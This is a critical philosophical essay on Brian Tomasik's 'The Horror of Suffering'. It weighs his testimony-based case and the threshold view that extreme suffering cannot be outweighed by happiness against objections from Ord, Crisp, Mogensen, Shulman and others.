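# Brian Tomasik's "The Horror of Suffering" and the argument from extreme pain

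## What the essay says and how it tries to persuade

"The Horror of Suffering" is an essay by the American writer Brian Tomasik on the website Essays on Reducing Suffering. It is about extreme suffering, which is so intense that the sufferer would, in that moment, give up anything to make it stop. Tomasik thinks such suffering is more serious than most people realise and that reducing suffering is the highest moral priority. The essay contains little formal argument. It is mostly examples and other people's testimony, followed by some reflection on how far to defer to those who disagree and a list of traditions that Tomasik counts as allies.

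Tomasik started the website Essays on Reducing Suffering in 2006, after the philosopher David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, offered to help set one up. According to the site's *History of This Website*, Tomasik had until then been an ordinary utilitarian, judging actions by the balance of happiness over suffering they produce. That view changed during 2006 under the influence of Pearce's writings and a friend who held that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. In the early years Tomasik wrote as "Alan Dawrst", the name used in *Worlds of Suffering*, a 2008 interview with the blog Hoover Hog. After four years as a software engineer at Microsoft, Tomasik helped start the think tank now called the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2013.

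Before all of this, at 15, Tomasik developed esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, from an unknown cause. For two or three months eating brought on hours of pain, and Tomasik ate only about one cracker or spoonful of cereal an hour and lost at least 30 pounds. Medicine helped, but irritation after meals continued for another four or five years. In *How Important Is Experiencing Suffering for Caring About Suffering?*, Tomasik suspects that the focus on suffering would be weaker without the illness. The dates are consistent with this, since Tomasik's view changed in 2006 and the irritation lasted until about 2008. But Tomasik also knows altruists in Switzerland and Berlin who reached the same priority largely through theory.

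Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding, who have surveyed these views, draw no sharp line around the family and include views about virtue and compassion as well as views concerned only with consequences. Negative utilitarianism is one branch. Its weak form gives suffering more weight than happiness, and its strong form counts only suffering. The threshold view lies between them and holds that happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering beyond some point. Tomasik (2013) described all three in *Three types of negative utilitarianism* and declined to choose, because they lead to roughly the same practical conclusions. The choice matters more for a reader of "The Horror of Suffering", because support for the weak form is far easier to find than support for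 the threshold view.

### From trodden ants to operating theatres

Tomasik opens with an afternoon walk on which winged ants covered the pavement. Passers-by had stepped on some, and there were too many to move out of the way. Tomasik found it awful to think of each death multiplied by the number of ants, even though the scene was tiny compared with nature as a whole. The passage has no testimony from those who suffer, and it depends on ants feeling pain. Tomasik assumes this here and only later touches on it, in a list of unsettled questions about which beings are conscious and whether brain size should count. A reader who doubts that insects feel anything will get little from the passage except a sense of the author.

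The next example is patients who wake during surgery. Tomasik puts their number at roughly 30,000 a year in the US, or 0.01% of the population, and quotes Carol Weihrer, who woke while surgeons were removing her diseased eye. Eleven years later she still had post-traumatic stress disorder and could sleep only for short periods.

Estimates of how often patients become aware during surgery depend heavily on how researchers ask. According to the 2025 review *Preventive strategies for reducing intraoperative awareness*, a national audit in the UK and Ireland that relied on patients coming forward found 1 case in 19,600, rising to 1 in 8,000 where anaesthetists had used muscle-paralysing drugs. Studies that interview patients with a standard questionnaire consistently find about 1 in 1,000 or more. *Awareness Among the Patients Under General Anesthesia* (2023) gives a figure of one or two per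 1,000, while *A survey of surgical patients’ perspectives and preferences towards general anesthesia techniques* (2023) cites published rates from 0.001% to 0.32%. The risk is higher in some operations. Sobot Novakovic, Cuk and colleagues (2023), in *Accidental Awareness Under General Anesthesia During Cesarean Section*, found 12 cases among 1,161 women. Al Jabri, Burad and Al Moosa (2024), in *Incidence, Associated Factors, and Behavioral Consequences of Intraoperative Awareness and Dreams*, reported one case among 300 patients in Oman (0.3%).

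Tomasik's figure of 30,000 cases a year is plausible if the interview studies are right. At their rate of one or two cases per 1,000, it would require 15 to 30 million general anaesthetics a year, a believable number for the United States. At the audit's rate, the same number of operations would produce only about 770 to 1,500 cases.

Either way, this is a count of people who were aware, and many of them were not in agony. *Awareness Among the Patients Under General Anesthesia* says that about 36% report some pain, which can be as slight as a sore throat, and that most recall only faint sounds or something like a dream. Lasting harm is less common, with up to a third having anxiety, nightmares or flashbacks. Tomasik introduces these patients as "conscious and screaming", but Weihrer says she was trying to scream and could not move, which is arguably worse.

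Tomasik next discusses pain that patients forget. Doctors who pass a camera into the gut often give midazolam, a sedative that can also stop new memories from forming. In a survey of endoscopists in southern Germany, 98% believed that patients under midazolam feel pain and do not remember it later. 48% reported screaming, 75% reported having to hold patients down, and 70% wanted the rooms soundproof. These are percentages of doctors, so an endoscopist who had heard one patient scream in a long career could be among the 48%. The survey is therefore evidence that such scenes happen, but weak evidence of how often. It also covers endoscopy in general, and Tomasik says only that its findings "may" apply to colonoscopy.

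Clinical trials give a less alarming but unclear picture. The systematic review *Midazolam for sedation before procedures in adults and children* (2021) pooled two endoscopy trials with 359 patients and found no overall difference between midazolam and placebo in how many patients remembered the procedure. The two trials' results differed so much that the pooled result is compatible with both almost complete forgetting and no forgetting. In *Efficacy and safety of midazolam combined with dezocine for sedation and analgesia* (2022), where patients also received an opioid, 33 of 45 remembered everything and four remembered nothing. Their average pain score for the colonoscopy was low, and 44 of the 45 would choose the same method again. This was a small group given one combination of drugs, but the results make it hard to believe that patients normally suffer agony during an endoscopy and then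 forget it.

Even so, the worry behind the example is sound. Amnesia is one of the recognised aims of sedation, according to *Assessing the Stability and Safety of Procedure during Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2015), and patients who remember a procedure may be less satisfied for that reason alone. A patient's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that the procedure was painless. Statistics on awareness during surgery have the same limitation, because anaesthetists count a case only if the patient recalls it.

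Tomasik follows the survey with a woman's account of her colonoscopy, which she tells in two versions. In the first, which she originally believed, she woke groggy, heard that all was well and went to lunch. In the second, which she remembered later, she was screaming for the doctors to stop. She pieced this together partly from what her boyfriend saw and heard, so it is weak evidence about that day. It works better as an illustration of what Tomasik elsewhere calls a person-moment, which is a person at one moment, whose judgement may differ from the same person's earlier or later one. At lunch the woman thought the procedure had gone fine, but she had not thought so while it was happening.

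### The empathy gap, and what testimony can carry

Tomasik then responds to friends who shrug off pain and find it odd to be so unwilling to give weight to other values. Tomasik answers that morality is not an "abstract, intellectual game" in which one picks an elegant viewpoint, and admits to playing that game a good deal. The essay cites Matt Ball, an animal advocate who used to argue about exploitation and liberation but then developed a chronic disease and now finds those earlier concerns ridiculous. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, takes a similar perspective when discussing omissions, arguing that suffering someone fails to prevent is as bad for the victim as suffering someone inflicts. Tomasik's appeal to the sufferer's perspective is somewhat unfair, though, because people may value knowledge or beauty for reasons unrelated to never having been ill. Pointing to their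 comfort may explain why they hold their view without showing that it is wrong.

"The Horror of Suffering" appeals to the empathy gap, the failure of people who are comfortable now to grasp how bad intense pain is, even pain they once felt. Tomasik's best illustration is Erich "Mancow" Muller, a conservative radio host in Chicago who underwent waterboarding to show that it was not torture and came out convinced that it was. The example is persuasive because Muller had committed himself to the opposite conclusion and had every reason to want it confirmed. Tomasik also cites Susan Sontag's remark that people who have never been through a war cannot imagine what it is like. He uses all of this to support a stronger claim, that at some level of agony no benefit outweighs the suffering.

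The testimony is meant to help close the gap, yet Tomasik also writes that nobody can internalise such pain without experiencing it. If that is right, no reader of Weihrer's account learns what she felt, but the account can still give readers a reason to distrust their own estimate and correct it upwards. Close attention to a single case may also shift a judgement that someone formed at a distance. Tomasik suggests in *Beauty-driven morality* (2013) that people for whom nature's intricacy outweighs the suffering in it may see the whole differently after seeing one injured animal up close. If they do not, Tomasik attributes the disagreement to a difference in brain wiring and claims no proof.

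Testimony is some of the best evidence of how bad an experience is, because the witnesses lived through it. They can compare the pain with other pain they have known, as the colonoscopy patient does when she mentions having given birth twice, and they can report that they would have done anything to end it. Testimony is much weaker evidence of how the pain compares with goods such as happiness. Muller found waterboarding far worse than he had expected, but this did not show him whether sparing one person from it matters more than a century of happiness for somebody else. Answering that requires a further premise about how to compare the two, which a more vivid description would not supply.

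Some witnesses do make comparisons, and they disagree. Tomasik is inclined to believe people who judge, while still in pain, that it is worth it for some greater good, and is more sceptical of people who have never felt the pain or who look back on it in comfort. Tomasik also raises a problem for this position, which is that some terminally ill patients cling to life in extreme pain. They may be irrational, or Tomasik may be unusual in not fearing death. Dax Cowart reached the opposite judgment from these patients. Cowart suffered terrible burns in 1973 and wanted to die, but doctors treated him against his will. Daniel (2016), in *Bibliography of Suffering-Focused Views*, quotes the philosopher Bengt Brülde as saying that Cowart was rather satisfied with his later life but still did not think it made up for what he had endured. Tomasik distrusts judgments made in hindsight, but comfort should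 have biased Cowart towards thinking that his later life did make up for the suffering.

### The companion page

Tomasik's scenes of burning, torture and animals being eaten alive appear mainly in a companion page, *On the Seriousness of Suffering*, and a later video, *Preventing Extreme Suffering Has Moral Priority*, rather than in "The Horror of Suffering". He compiled the companion page as a reminder, because the words "pain" and "suffering" can become abstract, and depictions of real cases bring back what they refer to. The page includes one verbal account, of Irukandji syndrome, which follows the sting of a small jellyfish. A woman who had experienced both the syndrome and childbirth said the pain at the peak of a contraction was comparable to Irukandji pain at its mildest.

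Tomasik also argues that people underestimate extreme physical pain, partly because they have little experience of it. Many say that mental pain is worse than physical pain, and Tomasik agrees that this is probably true of his own life. But people in rich countries live with anxiety, depression and social conflict, and seldom experience severe physical pain before a serious illness, a broken leg or childbirth, so their comparison reflects the pains they happen to have had. When they think of physical pain, minor aches come easily to mind because they are frequent. Most people have never felt anything like burning alive, and people tend to forget how bad their own worst pains were. Tomasik would rather be depressed for months or years than burn at the stake for one minute.

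This is plausible psychology, but Tomasik offers no measurements of how far people misjudge. It also casts doubt on that last preference, because Tomasik has never burned or felt an Irukandji sting and so is judging pain without having experienced it. One can reply that people only ever underrate such pain, which would make the preference safer than it looks. The Muller case fits that reply, but it is only one case.

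### The list of allies

The essay closes with a list that responds to the complaint that special concern for suffering is abnormal. Tomasik claims only that there is a long history of intuitions consistent with giving priority to preventing suffering. Readers who reach the list after the passage on agony can easily take it as support for the much stronger claim that nothing outweighs the worst suffering, but most of the entries do not support that claim.

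Prioritarians hold that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. However great the extra weight, enough benefits to better-off people can normally outweigh a benefit to someone worse off. Prioritarians also usually judge how badly off someone is over a whole life, which is why Tomasik does not quite accept the label. By that measure, a person with 80 extremely pleasant years and five seconds of torture is well off, but Tomasik would give those five seconds very high priority. Maximin, the rule of doing the best one can for whoever is worst off, does not allow trade-offs. But it rules them out even when the worst-off person is comfortable, so it is not specifically about suffering.

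The Asymmetry, a term Tomasik takes from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, is the view that it is wrong to create suffering but not wrong to fail to create happiness. It concerns bringing new beings into existence, so someone can accept it and still think that a living person's joys make up for that person's pains. Christoph Fehige goes further with "anti-frustrationism", the view that creating a preference and then fulfilling it has no value and so cannot compensate for a frustrated preference. This rules out a kind of outweighing, but it does so for trivial frustrations as much as for agony, so it gives no reason to draw a line at extreme suffering.

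Omelas is Ursula K. Le Guin's fictional city, whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. Many readers recoil from this arrangement. They may think that no happiness could outweigh what the child endures, or they may only object to making one person suffer for other people's pleasure, which doesn't apply when the same person both suffers and benefits. Tomasik quotes a rhetorical question from Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* about whether eternal happiness can compensate for a single moment of suffering. This quotation comes closest to the full claim that no happiness can outweigh such suffering.

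Buddhists seek release from suffering, and Tomasik cites scholarship in a footnote that finds negative utilitarianism the Western theory closest to Buddhist ethics. One of the cited works suggests only that the Buddhist thinker Shantideva might share the negative utilitarian's goals while rejecting the means. So Buddhism supports giving suffering priority, but the footnote does not settle whether any good could outweigh agony.

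The essay cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger last, as saying that everyone should agree, in principle, on minimising the overall amount of conscious suffering. Daniel reproduces a longer, more guarded version of the passage from the 2003 book *Being No One*. There Metzinger calls this a principle of negative utilitarianism, but he grants that no conclusive argument for it exists and mentions individual rights and long-term preferences as complications. He also restates the shared intuition as agreement that nobody should create additional suffering "without need", which implies that need can justify some. In *Suffering*, Metzinger (2016) again takes minimisation as the aim and derives six logical possibilities for it.

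Daniel lists better allies for Tomasik's view, several of them Swedish. Brülde thinks some suffering may be too intense for any trade-off, within one life or between lives. Ingemar Hedenius could not see that all the beauty in the world counterbalances the worst of it. Ragnar Ohlsson argued in 1979 that even large increases in other people's happiness cannot compensate for suffering so severe that the person would rather be dead. Tomasik's own list includes none of the three, though it ends by referring readers to a fuller bibliography. Ohlsson also specifies which suffering cannot be outweighed more definitely than "The Horror of Suffering" does.

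## Can any amount of happiness outweigh extreme pain?

"The Horror of Suffering" makes its strongest claim in a short passage about whether people can compare emotions at all. In 2006 a friend told Tomasik that some emotions seem incomparable, because a person in one emotional state can barely make sense of memories of another. Tomasik replied that people have to compare them anyway, and that every decision implies an exchange rate, meaning how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. But he saw some wisdom in the friend's view, and argues in the essay that comparison breaks down at the extreme. The argument runs roughly as follows:

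1. Animals trade pains against benefits. They put up with the cold to find food, and crabs that receive electric shocks are more reluctant to give up a good shell than a poor one.
2. This ability gives out at some intensity of pain, when all of the animal's resources go into escaping.
3. Beyond that intensity, the sufferer would accept no benefit in return for letting the pain go on.
4. Because of the empathy gap, observers who have not felt such pain cannot overrule the sufferer's verdict.
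5. So the suffering is worse than all the pleasures the future could hold.

Steps 2 and 3 are in tension. Tomasik supports them with a speech by O'Brien, the torturer in George Orwell's *1984*, who likens giving in to the unendurable to clutching at a rope while falling. But a falling person clutches at the rope without weighing it against everything else in life. If extreme pain shuts down the ability to compare, the sufferer's refusal of every benefit may not be a judgment that the pain outweighs those benefits. An observer who doubts that it does would then not be overruling the sufferer's judgment.

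Even if the argument works, it shows only that the pain is worse than all possible pleasures to the sufferer at that moment. It does not show that the pain is morally worse, which is what matters when weighing one person's suffering against other people's happiness. An addict in withdrawal may want a dose more than anything else in the world, but few people conclude that supplying it matters most. Tomasik is careful at first to say only that the suffering is worse "for an organism" in that state. But he then draws a moral conclusion from this when he warns against accepting extreme suffering for the sake of greater happiness.

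Vinding (2020), in *On purported positive goods "outweighing" suffering*, thinks that people who believe happiness can outweigh extreme suffering have more to explain than those who deny it. He asks in what sense many other people's pleasure outweighs the suffering of someone who finds it unbearable and beyond compensation. A classical utilitarian would probably answer that the pleasure outweighs it in the total, though not from any particular person's point of view. This answer does little to justify the claim, but the lack of a justification does not show that the sufferer's ranking is the correct moral one.

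### Siding with the person in agony

Tomasik's later essay *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015, last substantially revised in 2017) tries to fill the gap. He examines parts of a painful experience, such as the body's alarm signals, the learning that follows and the urge to make it stop, and finds that many have counterparts in pleasure. He does not claim that suffering is by nature stronger than happiness. The worst pains of evolved animals do exceed their best pleasures, plausibly because an animal can lose all its future offspring in one moment but can never gain nearly as much in one. Yet Tomasik thinks someone could build a mind that would willingly endure torture for some immense pleasure, and he would still give priority to preventing the torture, so that priority has to come from ethics rather than from how brains work.

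The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objected that anyone who gives suffering more weight than the sufferers do is imposing a personal taste, like someone who dislikes mushrooms and declares them bad for everybody. Tomasik agrees to use people's own scale but replies that a person does not have a single scale. Someone calm might accept torture for a large enough reward, would regret the bargain during the torture, and might approve of it again later, having forgotten how bad the pain was. Tomasik sees "no impartial point" from which to settle the dispute between these person-moments and sides with the one in agony.

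But the lack of a neutral judge does not favour that choice over others. One could equally side with the calm person who made the bargain, or give every moment an equal vote, so that decades of contentment would outvote an hour of torture. Tomasik also accepts Andrew McKnight's point that choices made in the heat of the moment are unreliable guides to how good or bad an experience is. The changes in the brain during extreme torture are presumably not infinitely greater than those during moderate suffering. So Tomasik turns to a thought experiment that does not depend on what the sufferer would choose.

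In Tomasik's thought experiment, you are alone in a room with a button that would create one mind in torture and two in bliss. The bliss would be about as intense as the torture, and you could not help the tortured mind. Tomasik finds it obvious that you should not press the button and suspects that at least half of people would agree.

Refusing to press the button does not commit anyone to the threshold view. Someone who counts suffering three times as heavily as happiness would also refuse, but would press the button if it created four blissful minds. The refusal supports the threshold view only if it holds however many blissful minds the button would create. For readers who cannot imagine bliss that intense, Tomasik suggests a milder case, in which one person is frightened during an interrogation and two people kiss after a separation. But anyone who still refuses is denying that the happiness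 outweighs a fear well short of unbearable, so the intuition may have little to do with extreme suffering.

Other people might refuse to press the button because it seems unfair for one mind to suffer while two others benefit. Tomasik expects that more of them would press it if it created a single mind alternating between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He does not think this should change the answer, because the person-moment under torture never experiences the later bliss. His reply depends on treating moments as if they were separate people, which many who accept trade-offs within a life would reject.

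### A threshold set by consent

Tomasik tries to define the threshold with consent-based negative utilitarianism. Suffering crosses the threshold if, at any moment while enduring it, the person would not agree to continue for any later reward. If the person would agree at every moment, happiness can outweigh the pain. Someone who gets up with an alarm clock to spend the day with a friend would normally agree throughout. The view also partly answers Ord's complaint that negative utilitarians override people's own choices, because it allows every trade that people still endorse while they are suffering. But it overrides the choice of someone who agrees to torture, begs for it to stop and is later glad of the reward.

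The test has a problem when the sufferer gains nothing in return. Such a person has no selfish reason to accept even a pinprick, and if they refuse, the pinprick counts as suffering that no happiness can outweigh. Tomasik suggests imagining that this person will go on to live through all the pleasures and pains in the world, and asking whether they would then consent. Most people would accept a pinprick on those terms and refuse sufficiently extreme pain. But he admits that some might not care about paradise, and that the idea of one brain having every creature's experiences is not quite coherent. The amended test also relies on an imaginary person's consent, whereas the original relied on the consent of the actual sufferer, who will never receive those pleasures.

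In Tomasik's test, a person who has accepted torture in exchange for a reward can, while in agony, either continue or cease to exist. Elliot Olds proposed adding a "reset", which returns the person, brain state included, to the moment of the decision. They would make the same decision again, so the reset offers immediate relief without rejecting the bargain. If they prefer it to ceasing to exist, they arguably still endorse the trade even while in agony. Tomasik expects that he would choose nonexistence to avoid going through the torture again, but grants that others might choose differently. Olds's proposal exposes a weakness in the original test, since people who beg for pain to stop may just want immediate relief and would accept any means of getting it.

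The most damaging objection, raised by several readers, applies the same test to pleasure. Someone might think that a brief, extreme pleasure is not worth a long period of suffering afterwards, but once they taste it, accept any amount of later suffering to prolong it. The objection is that if a person's judgment in a moment of agony can rule out a trade, their judgment in a moment of bliss should be able to require one. Tomasik calls this "consent-based positive utilitarianism" and concedes that it is a valid, if counterintuitive, view. He prefers the negative version because it fits his "emotion-driven intuitions", and adds that one could equally imagine an agent who would give up all future happiness to save a paperclip.

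Consent was supposed to explain why suffering takes priority, but if the same test can give priority to pleasure, we need another explanation. Tomasik argues that people who never exist do not miss happiness, whereas someone in torment is not fine. That is a reason against creating happy minds if others would be tortured as a result, but it helps less in the mirror case, where the person already exists and badly wants the pleasure to continue. Tomasik notes that this person's motive might really be aversion to the pain of stopping, but this need not be true of every possible mind.

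### From one hour of torture to a great many headaches

Ord's best-known objection to the threshold view is that it requires "a very strange discontinuity" in the value of suffering or happiness. He raised it in a 2013 essay that the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* reproduces and disputes. Ord's example runs from a million people in agony down to a single pinprick, but a simpler series shows the same problem.

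Rate an hour of torture at 100 and an hour of mild headache at 1, using the numbers only to rank the pains. One person endures the torture. It seems worse for ten people to endure an hour at 99, which they could hardly tell apart from 100. It seems worse again for a hundred people to endure an hour at 98. After 99 such steps, 10⁹⁹ people have a mild headache for an hour, and this is worse than the original torture. If one happy day makes up for one headache, then 10⁹⁹ happy days make up for all of them, and therefore for the torture too. The argument has four premises:

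1. For every pain in the series, an hour of the next milder pain for ten people is worse than an hour of that pain for one person.
2. Multiplying the number of people on both sides by the same amount does not change which side is worse.
3. If A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C.
4. Enough happiness can outweigh any number of mild headaches.

On the threshold view, happiness can outweigh headaches but not the torture. Supporters who also keep premises 2 and 3 must deny the first premise at some step, even if the ten people in it are replaced with a thousand or a billion. If they deny it at the step from 70 to 69, they must hold that an hour at 70 for one person is worse than an hour at 69 for any number of people.

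Tomasik had noticed much the same conflict in his own beliefs. *Am I NLU or NU?*, from March 2013, lists four intuitions that cannot all be true: (1) goodness and badness grow in proportion to duration and the number of minds; (2) for any pain, a large enough amount of slightly milder pain is worse; (3) happiness can make up for small pains; and (4) nothing could make up for a day in hell. He refused to give up the first and thought it "a big stretch" to deny the second. He was tempted to reject the third and say that happiness cannot make up even for small pains. This would avoid a break between pains that happiness can outweigh and pains it cannot, but it would mean giving up paradise to prevent one pinprick. By 2015, with the consent test, he had in effect accepted the break.

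According to Tomasik, the break then falls naturally at the intensity where a person would press "Stop" instead of "Continue". But people switch from yes to no at some point in any trade. A worker who would do a job for $100 but not for $99 does not think the last dollar is infinitely important. The intensity at which someone presses "Stop" also depends on the reward, and the threshold view needs an intensity at which no reward would be enough. The rewards needed just below that intensity might already be enormous, which would make the change less abrupt, but some reward could still offset a pain just below the threshold, while no reward could offset a barely worse one.

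Knutsson (2016) argues in reply to Ord that a supporter of the threshold view can say some suffering is worse than any number of some other things without calling any suffering "infinitely worse" than another. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that Ord assumes real numbers can represent the value of everything, which rules out the threshold view from the start. These are fair objections to Ord's wording, but they do not answer the four-premise version, which requires only a judgment about which of two situations is worse.

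A threshold view can be consistent. Tomasik reports a suggestion from a reader called Karn, who gives *k* sufferers at intensity level *i* a badness of *k* × ω^*i*, where ω is an infinite number. No finite number of sufferers at one level can then equal the badness of a single sufferer at the next. But this puts a threshold between every two adjacent levels, so one headache would be worse than any finite number of slightly milder ones.

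### Baldness, scattered seconds and a ceiling on happiness

Some defenders accept that there is a boundary but deny that it is sharp. One is the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp. In *Pessimism about the Future* (2022), a paper on whether it would be bad for an asteroid to end all sentient life on Earth, he suggests that no amount of pleasure can counterbalance one hour of severe torture. He cites Tomasik's "Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?" (dated 2017) among earlier works on this kind of view, but does not cite "The Horror of Suffering".

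Crisp, like Knutsson before him, compares agony to baldness. If we remove hairs from a head one at a time, there may be no clear point at which it becomes bald, but a hairless head is certainly bald. Similarly, we can know that an hour of torture is agonising and an hour with a hangnail is not, without knowing where agony begins. The comparison shows that a series of plausible small steps can lead to a false conclusion. It does less to explain how one small step could make such a large difference. Vagueness can leave it unsettled which step fails, but some step must fail, and at that step one person's pain is worse than a slightly milder pain in any number of people. Removing a single hair makes no comparable difference. Crisp's answer, borrowed from the philosopher James Griffin, is that pain takes on a new quality along the way, that of being agonising.

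Vinding's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* (2020) uses a result by the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz to avoid a break between neighbouring harms in a sequence. Suppose three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. In a sequence that runs from a stubbed toe to one, two and then three seconds of torment, enough of each harm is worse than one instance of the next, yet no number of stubbed toes is as bad as three seconds of torment.

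Vinding's example requires rejecting the premise that multiplying both sides by the same number preserves the comparison. If a thousand stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment, the premise implies that three thousand are worse than three seconds, but in Vinding's example they are not. This is easier to accept if one person suffers all three seconds, since the third second of continuous torment may be worse than the first, but harder if three strangers suffer one second each. Tomasik could not reject the premise without giving up the proportionality that he found more obvious than any of his other intuitions.

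Crisp faces a related problem about time. Suppose you can either die painlessly now or endure an hour of torture and then live happily for as long as you like. Choosing death does not seem unreasonable. But if the torture were divided into 3,600 separate seconds, spread very far apart over that life, choosing death to avoid an occasional bad second would look like a clear mistake. This suggests that people who refuse the single hour are paying too little attention to the happiness that follows.

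Crisp replies that anyone who accepts his claim about the hour must regard the scattered seconds as equally bad, and can accuse the objector of looking at one second and failing to grasp the sum. He adds that torture involves dread and humiliation as well as physical pain, and that nobody can grasp how bad these are without imagining them over a stretch of time. This is a reason to doubt that a second of torture is only a twinge. But a second taken from an hour of dread may contain hardly any dread. If so, the scattered seconds are less bad than the hour, and Crisp's claim holds only for continuous torture.

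Tomasik's position is more extreme. When a forum user offered him a thousand years of bliss for a picosecond in hell, he replied that a picosecond was too short to be a coherent experience, but that he would not accept even a fraction of a second in hell for that much bliss. Another user said he would work really hard to get such an offer.

Knutsson instead suggests putting a ceiling on the value of happiness. If all happiness together can never be worth more than a million units, it can outweigh 500,000 units of suffering but not two million. This avoids a sharp break in how bad pain is, but extreme suffering is then no longer special, because if a mild headache counts as one unit, happiness could not outweigh two million headaches either.

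Crisp argues only that it is at least as reasonable to believe that nothing could compensate for an hour of torture as to believe the opposite or be unsure. He also allows that a pleasure could be great enough to outweigh any amount of suffering, though he finds this somewhat less plausible. His replies are good enough to support his claim about torture. They show that a careful person can hold the threshold view, but they give someone who does not hold it little reason to change their mind.

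### A proof about whole lives

*The weight of suffering* (Mogensen 2022) gives a more direct argument for a kind of threshold view, although Mogensen does not endorse the result. The first main premise is that some number of lives of terrible torture, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The second is that enough of these mildly bad lives can outweigh any collection of good lives. Mogensen also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that the rankings are transitive (as in premise 3 above), and that adding the same people to both populations does not change their ranking.

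Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than a thousand mildly bad ones. By repeated addition, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten trillion mildly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise. The same argument works with any number in place of a thousand, so one tortured life must be worse than any number of mildly bad lives. For any collection of good lives, some number of mildly bad lives would outweigh it. One tortured life is worse than all of those mildly bad lives, so it outweighs the good lives too.

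Mogensen's argument helps Tomasik less than it may seem to. Mogensen is weighing whole lives, and a long, happy life with one hour of torture need not count as a tortured life. His premise about the ten billion lives of agony also rules out the kind of trade used in the headache series, so anyone convinced by that series will reject the premise. Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with his conclusion is that it appears to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable, since some future lives will almost certainly be terrible. One could avoid this implication by accepting that enough mildly bad lives are worse than ten billion lives of agony, or by holding that some lives are good enough to make up for any number of mildly bad ones.

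## Is the judgement a bias?

Human beings can feel pain as intense as torture, but probably no pleasure that matches it. Carl Shulman thinks this makes them poor judges of whether pleasure could ever make up for torture. Shulman is a researcher in effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the best ways of doing good. He raised the objection in 2012, partly in the essay "Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?" and partly in reply to a comment by Tomasik. It runs as follows:

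1. An animal that dies loses all the offspring it might still have had, while a single mating gains it much less.
2. Evolution therefore made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures.
3. Other minds, such as artificial ones, could feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains.
4. People's intuitions about happiness and suffering come from lives without such pleasures.
5. So a person who had felt both extremes would be less focused on suffering.

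Tomasik calls the missing pleasure superhappiness. Shulman's conclusion is modest, since someone could become less focused on suffering and still give it ten times the weight of happiness. The conclusion is a bigger problem for the threshold view, because that view depends heavily on the feeling that nothing compares with agony.

Most of Shulman's essay is about whether matter built to produce pleasure would yield as much pleasure per joule as matter built to produce pain would yield pain. According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, the essay introduced the word "hedonium" for the first kind of matter. Knutsson replied in 2017 that nobody has defined units of pleasure or pain, just as nobody has defined units for comparing fear with pride. He added that the most efficient hardware might produce many faint pleasures, so equal efficiency would not imply equal intensity. These points weaken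 the claim about energy, but the objection to Tomasik requires only that much stronger pleasures be possible, which Knutsson does not dispute.

The blogger Omnizoid repeated the objection in *Against negative utilitarianism* (2021), adding that people may mistake something immensely bad for something that nothing could outweigh, much as they mistake the astronomically unlikely for the impossible. In the comments, Tomasik admitted that he could not conceive of such bliss and might change his mind if he felt it. He had "some doubts" about rejecting one minute of torture for 10¹⁰⁰ years of bliss, though he would refuse it for himself. Omnizoid thought we should go by what people would care about if they were fully rational and informed.

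### Every value has a history

Tomasik's fullest reply is the essay *Is my suffering focus a bias based on unfamiliarity with superhappiness?* He grants that superhappiness is probably possible and that his horror of torture plausibly reflects how human brains happen to work, sharpened by his illness as a teenager. But he doesn't think this discredits his judgement, because every value has an origin of this kind. Many people want the far future to be varied and would be disappointed by a universe filled with copies of one perfect experience. They may want variety only because boredom drove their ancestors to explore, but they still want it. Evolution also explains why people care about pleasure, so the same objection would apply to a utilitarian who would gladly fill the universe with identical bliss.

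This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a value. Shulman's more specific complaint is that Tomasik ranks superhappiness far below relief from torture without having felt anything like superhappiness. People who prefer variety, by contrast, have experienced both variety and monotony.

Tomasik responds that experiencing superhappiness would probably change his values as well as inform him. In his view, suffering is a state one wants to end, and happiness is plausibly a state one wants to continue. Superhappiness would then involve an enormously strong desire, some of which would probably last. He already gives happiness slightly more weight when he is in a good mood, and he describes his present values as "like a glass vase" that could easily break on a long journey. He compares the experience to a pill that would make Gandhi want to murder,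 which Gandhi would refuse, and to rewiring someone's brain so that they feel overwhelming patriotism. That person might care more about their country afterwards, but this would not show that they had been wrong before.

He had made the same argument in "The Horror of Suffering". He wrote that letting other things displace the importance of suffering would be "a failure of goal preservation", like an altruist starting to spend everything on mansions and expensive cars. The comparison assumes that the change in values is for the worse, which is what it needs to show. Most readers think the altruist has changed for the worse, but it's less obvious that someone who cares more about happiness after feeling a great deal of it has done so. The essay also answers a critic who said that suffering had biased Tomasik, just as going hungry as a child leads someone to keep a year of food in the basement.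 Tomasik replied, "My moral biases are what make me me." The hoarder may be wrong about the chance of another famine, whereas Tomasik thinks his disagreement with the critic is about values.

But Tomasik treats experiences of pain quite differently. In the original essay, he distrusts comfortable people's judgements because of the empathy gap, and he presents Muller's change of mind about waterboarding as a discovery. Yet if suffering is a desire for one's state to end, waterboarding must have given Muller a very strong desire too, and some of it may have lasted. Tomasik partly concedes the parallel when he says that, if he tried superhappiness, it would be only fair to try "supersuffering" as well. If people learn how much something matters by experiencing it intensely, they should learn from superhappiness too. But if such experiences mostly change people's motives, Muller's conversion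 is weak evidence, and comfortable people who give torture little weight may be missing less than Tomasik thinks.

People could use the same reply to defend almost any other value. Tomasik mentions patriotism and sadism to show how odd it would be to try out every possible motive, but patriots and sadists could give this reply too. A patriot who favours torturing prisoners, for example, could refuse to undergo waterboarding because it might weaken his patriotism.

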